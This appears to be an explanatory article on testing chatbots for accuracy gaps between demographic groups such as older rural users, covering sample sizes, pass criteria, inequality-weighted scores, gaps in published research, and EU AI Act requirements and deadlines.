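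A tester would need a random sample of about 91,000 people to include 1,090 with all three traits. It is much cheaper to recruit the 1,090 directly and then give them less weight in the average for the whole population.

Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by 20, which raises the number of cases needed per group from about 1,090 to about 2,080. A tester with a limited budget may do better by choosing a few important groups in advance and treating any other gap as a reason for a second test.

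### Changing a label or testing real people

The most efficient way to compare groups is to ask a model the same question twice and change only the description of the user. The question is then equally hard for both groups, so fewer questions are needed. Suppose adding "I am 74" turns 6 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 1 per cent from wrong to right. About 220 questions would be enough to detect this five-point drop in accuracy with 80 per cent power, whereas testing the groups on separate questions would take 1,090 for each group.

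A label test can show that the description of the user caused the change, but that description may affect a model more than the clues in an ordinary conversation do. The test also leaves out much of how real users differ, including what they ask, how they phrase it, and whether they notice a mistake or give up halfway through a long answer.

A test with real people captures all of this, but it makes a gap harder to explain. If older people get good answers to 70 per cent of their questions and younger people to 80 per cent, the older people may simply have asked harder questions. A tester can narrow down the cause by rewriting the older people's questions in plain, standard wording, without changing the facts, and running them again. If the rate rises to 78 per cent, most of the gap came from the wording. If it stays at 70, the model probably lacks the knowledge or the questions are harder.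 The tester can then add and remove a stated age to see whether that also affects the answers.

Some failures appear only when people try to use the answer. The pensioner might get correct instructions for blocking a stolen bank card but be unable to find the menu they mention. For tasks like this, the tester should record whether she blocked the card.

### What should count as passing?

A test that finds no significant gap doesn't show that a model treats groups equally, because small samples can miss large gaps. Suppose a model is right 76 per cent of the time for 120 older, rural, poor people and 80 per cent of the time for almost 10,000 others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the model could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points better to 12 points worse for the smaller group. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a developer could pass by testing fewer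 people.

A better rule is to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the model only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit. With a limit of five percentage points and 1,090 cases per group, a model that is right about 80 per cent of the time would pass if the measured gap was below about 1.6 points. A model that was equally accurate for both groups would pass only about two times in three. The limit should depend on how much harm errors can do, so five points may be tolerable for restaurant suggestions but not for advice about mixing medicines.

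A limit on the gap between groups also needs a minimum standard for each group, since a developer could otherwise close the gap by making answers worse for the groups that are served best. Sorensen and colleagues recommend benchmarks that report every objective separately. One model is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. If each group's results are treated as a separate objective, a model that only lowered younger users' results to the level of older users' would not count as better.

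Often neither of two models is better for everyone, and a tester who wants a single ranking has to decide how much inequality matters. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula that makes the choice explicit:

overall score = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − α))

Here u is how well the model serves each person, and α sets how heavily inequality is penalized. A different formula applies when α is 1. Suppose model A scores 0.80 for a younger person and 0.40 for an older one, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.55.

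| Value of α | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plain average) | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Infinite (only the worst-off person counts) | 0.400 | 0.550 |

Model A does better on the plain average, and model B does better on the other two. The formula treats one person's 0.6 as equal to another's, which may be wrong if older people rate answers more politely. Publishing each group's score alongside the total lets readers choose a different α.

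Opinion tests need other standards. A simulated survey should match each group's answers better than guessing every option equally often would, and ideally as closely as a second sample of real people from that group would. An advice chatbot should include the main views of each group, whatever the group's size.

### What testers and developers report

Published testing often falls far short of this. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track and reflect on their emotions. Only one study covered people over 60, and it tested a talking robot on two people aged between 80 and 90. Even if a tool works for both people in a test that small, its true success rate could be as low as about 22 per cent.

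Of the other studies, 17 recruited people aged 18 to 25 and 16 recruited people aged 18 to 40. Ten did not report ages. Twenty-seven of the 45 studies had 25 participants or fewer, too few to compare age groups even if the researchers had recruited a mixture. Many of these tools are university prototypes, and some are meant for students, so the review doesn't show how companies test general chatbots. But loneliness and bereavement are common in old age, and there is almost no evidence that such tools help older people.

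Research on representation itself has a milder form of the problem. Sen and colleagues found that 20 per cent of the studies they reviewed did not break down their results by group. Loakman and Lin asked their respondents' ages but did not report results by age or region, because the sample was so uneven. That was sensible with so few older respondents, but it shows how uneven recruitment can leave results for some groups unreported.

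Sen and colleagues want the documents that accompany models and datasets to state the target population and the demographic categories tested. For a chatbot, this information would fit naturally in the system card, where the developer describes a new model and its safety tests. A useful entry would give the number of people or cases in each group, the result with its margin of error, and whether the groups were real users or labels in a prompt. A reader told only that a model "shows low bias" could not tell whether anyone had tested it on rural pensioners.

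### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties of this kind, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's current text of *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test such systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and, where relevant, take account of the geographical setting. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination.

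Article 10 does not specify a sample size or a maximum gap between groups. A test set of 10,000 people that included 120 older, rural, poor people would match the population in the earlier example, but it could reliably detect a shortfall for that group only if the shortfall was about 12 points or more. Article 10 does not specify whether such a test set would be "sufficiently" representative.

The Act's nearest equivalent to subgroup reporting is in the European Commission's *Article 13*, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a benefits office, so a pensioner whose application the system assesses may never see them.

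Neither duty applies yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the law, so the standards still in development may affect how companies test more than Article 10 itself does.

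*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, places chatbots among the systems with transparency duties, which address risks such as users mistaking a machine for a person. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it talks to the public, but the same language model could come under Article 10 if a public authority used it to decide who qualifies for benefits. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and so must organisations that use such a system to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

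The law that postponed the deadlines, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made some bias testing easier. Adopted in July 2026, it lets providers of any AI system or model use sensitive personal data to detect and correct serious biases, if no other data would work and they follow strict safeguards. For example, they must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and political opinions as sensitive, but not age, income or address, so the change helps most with tests that combine age or residence with a trait such as disability. The permission does not oblige providers to test systems that are not high-risk.
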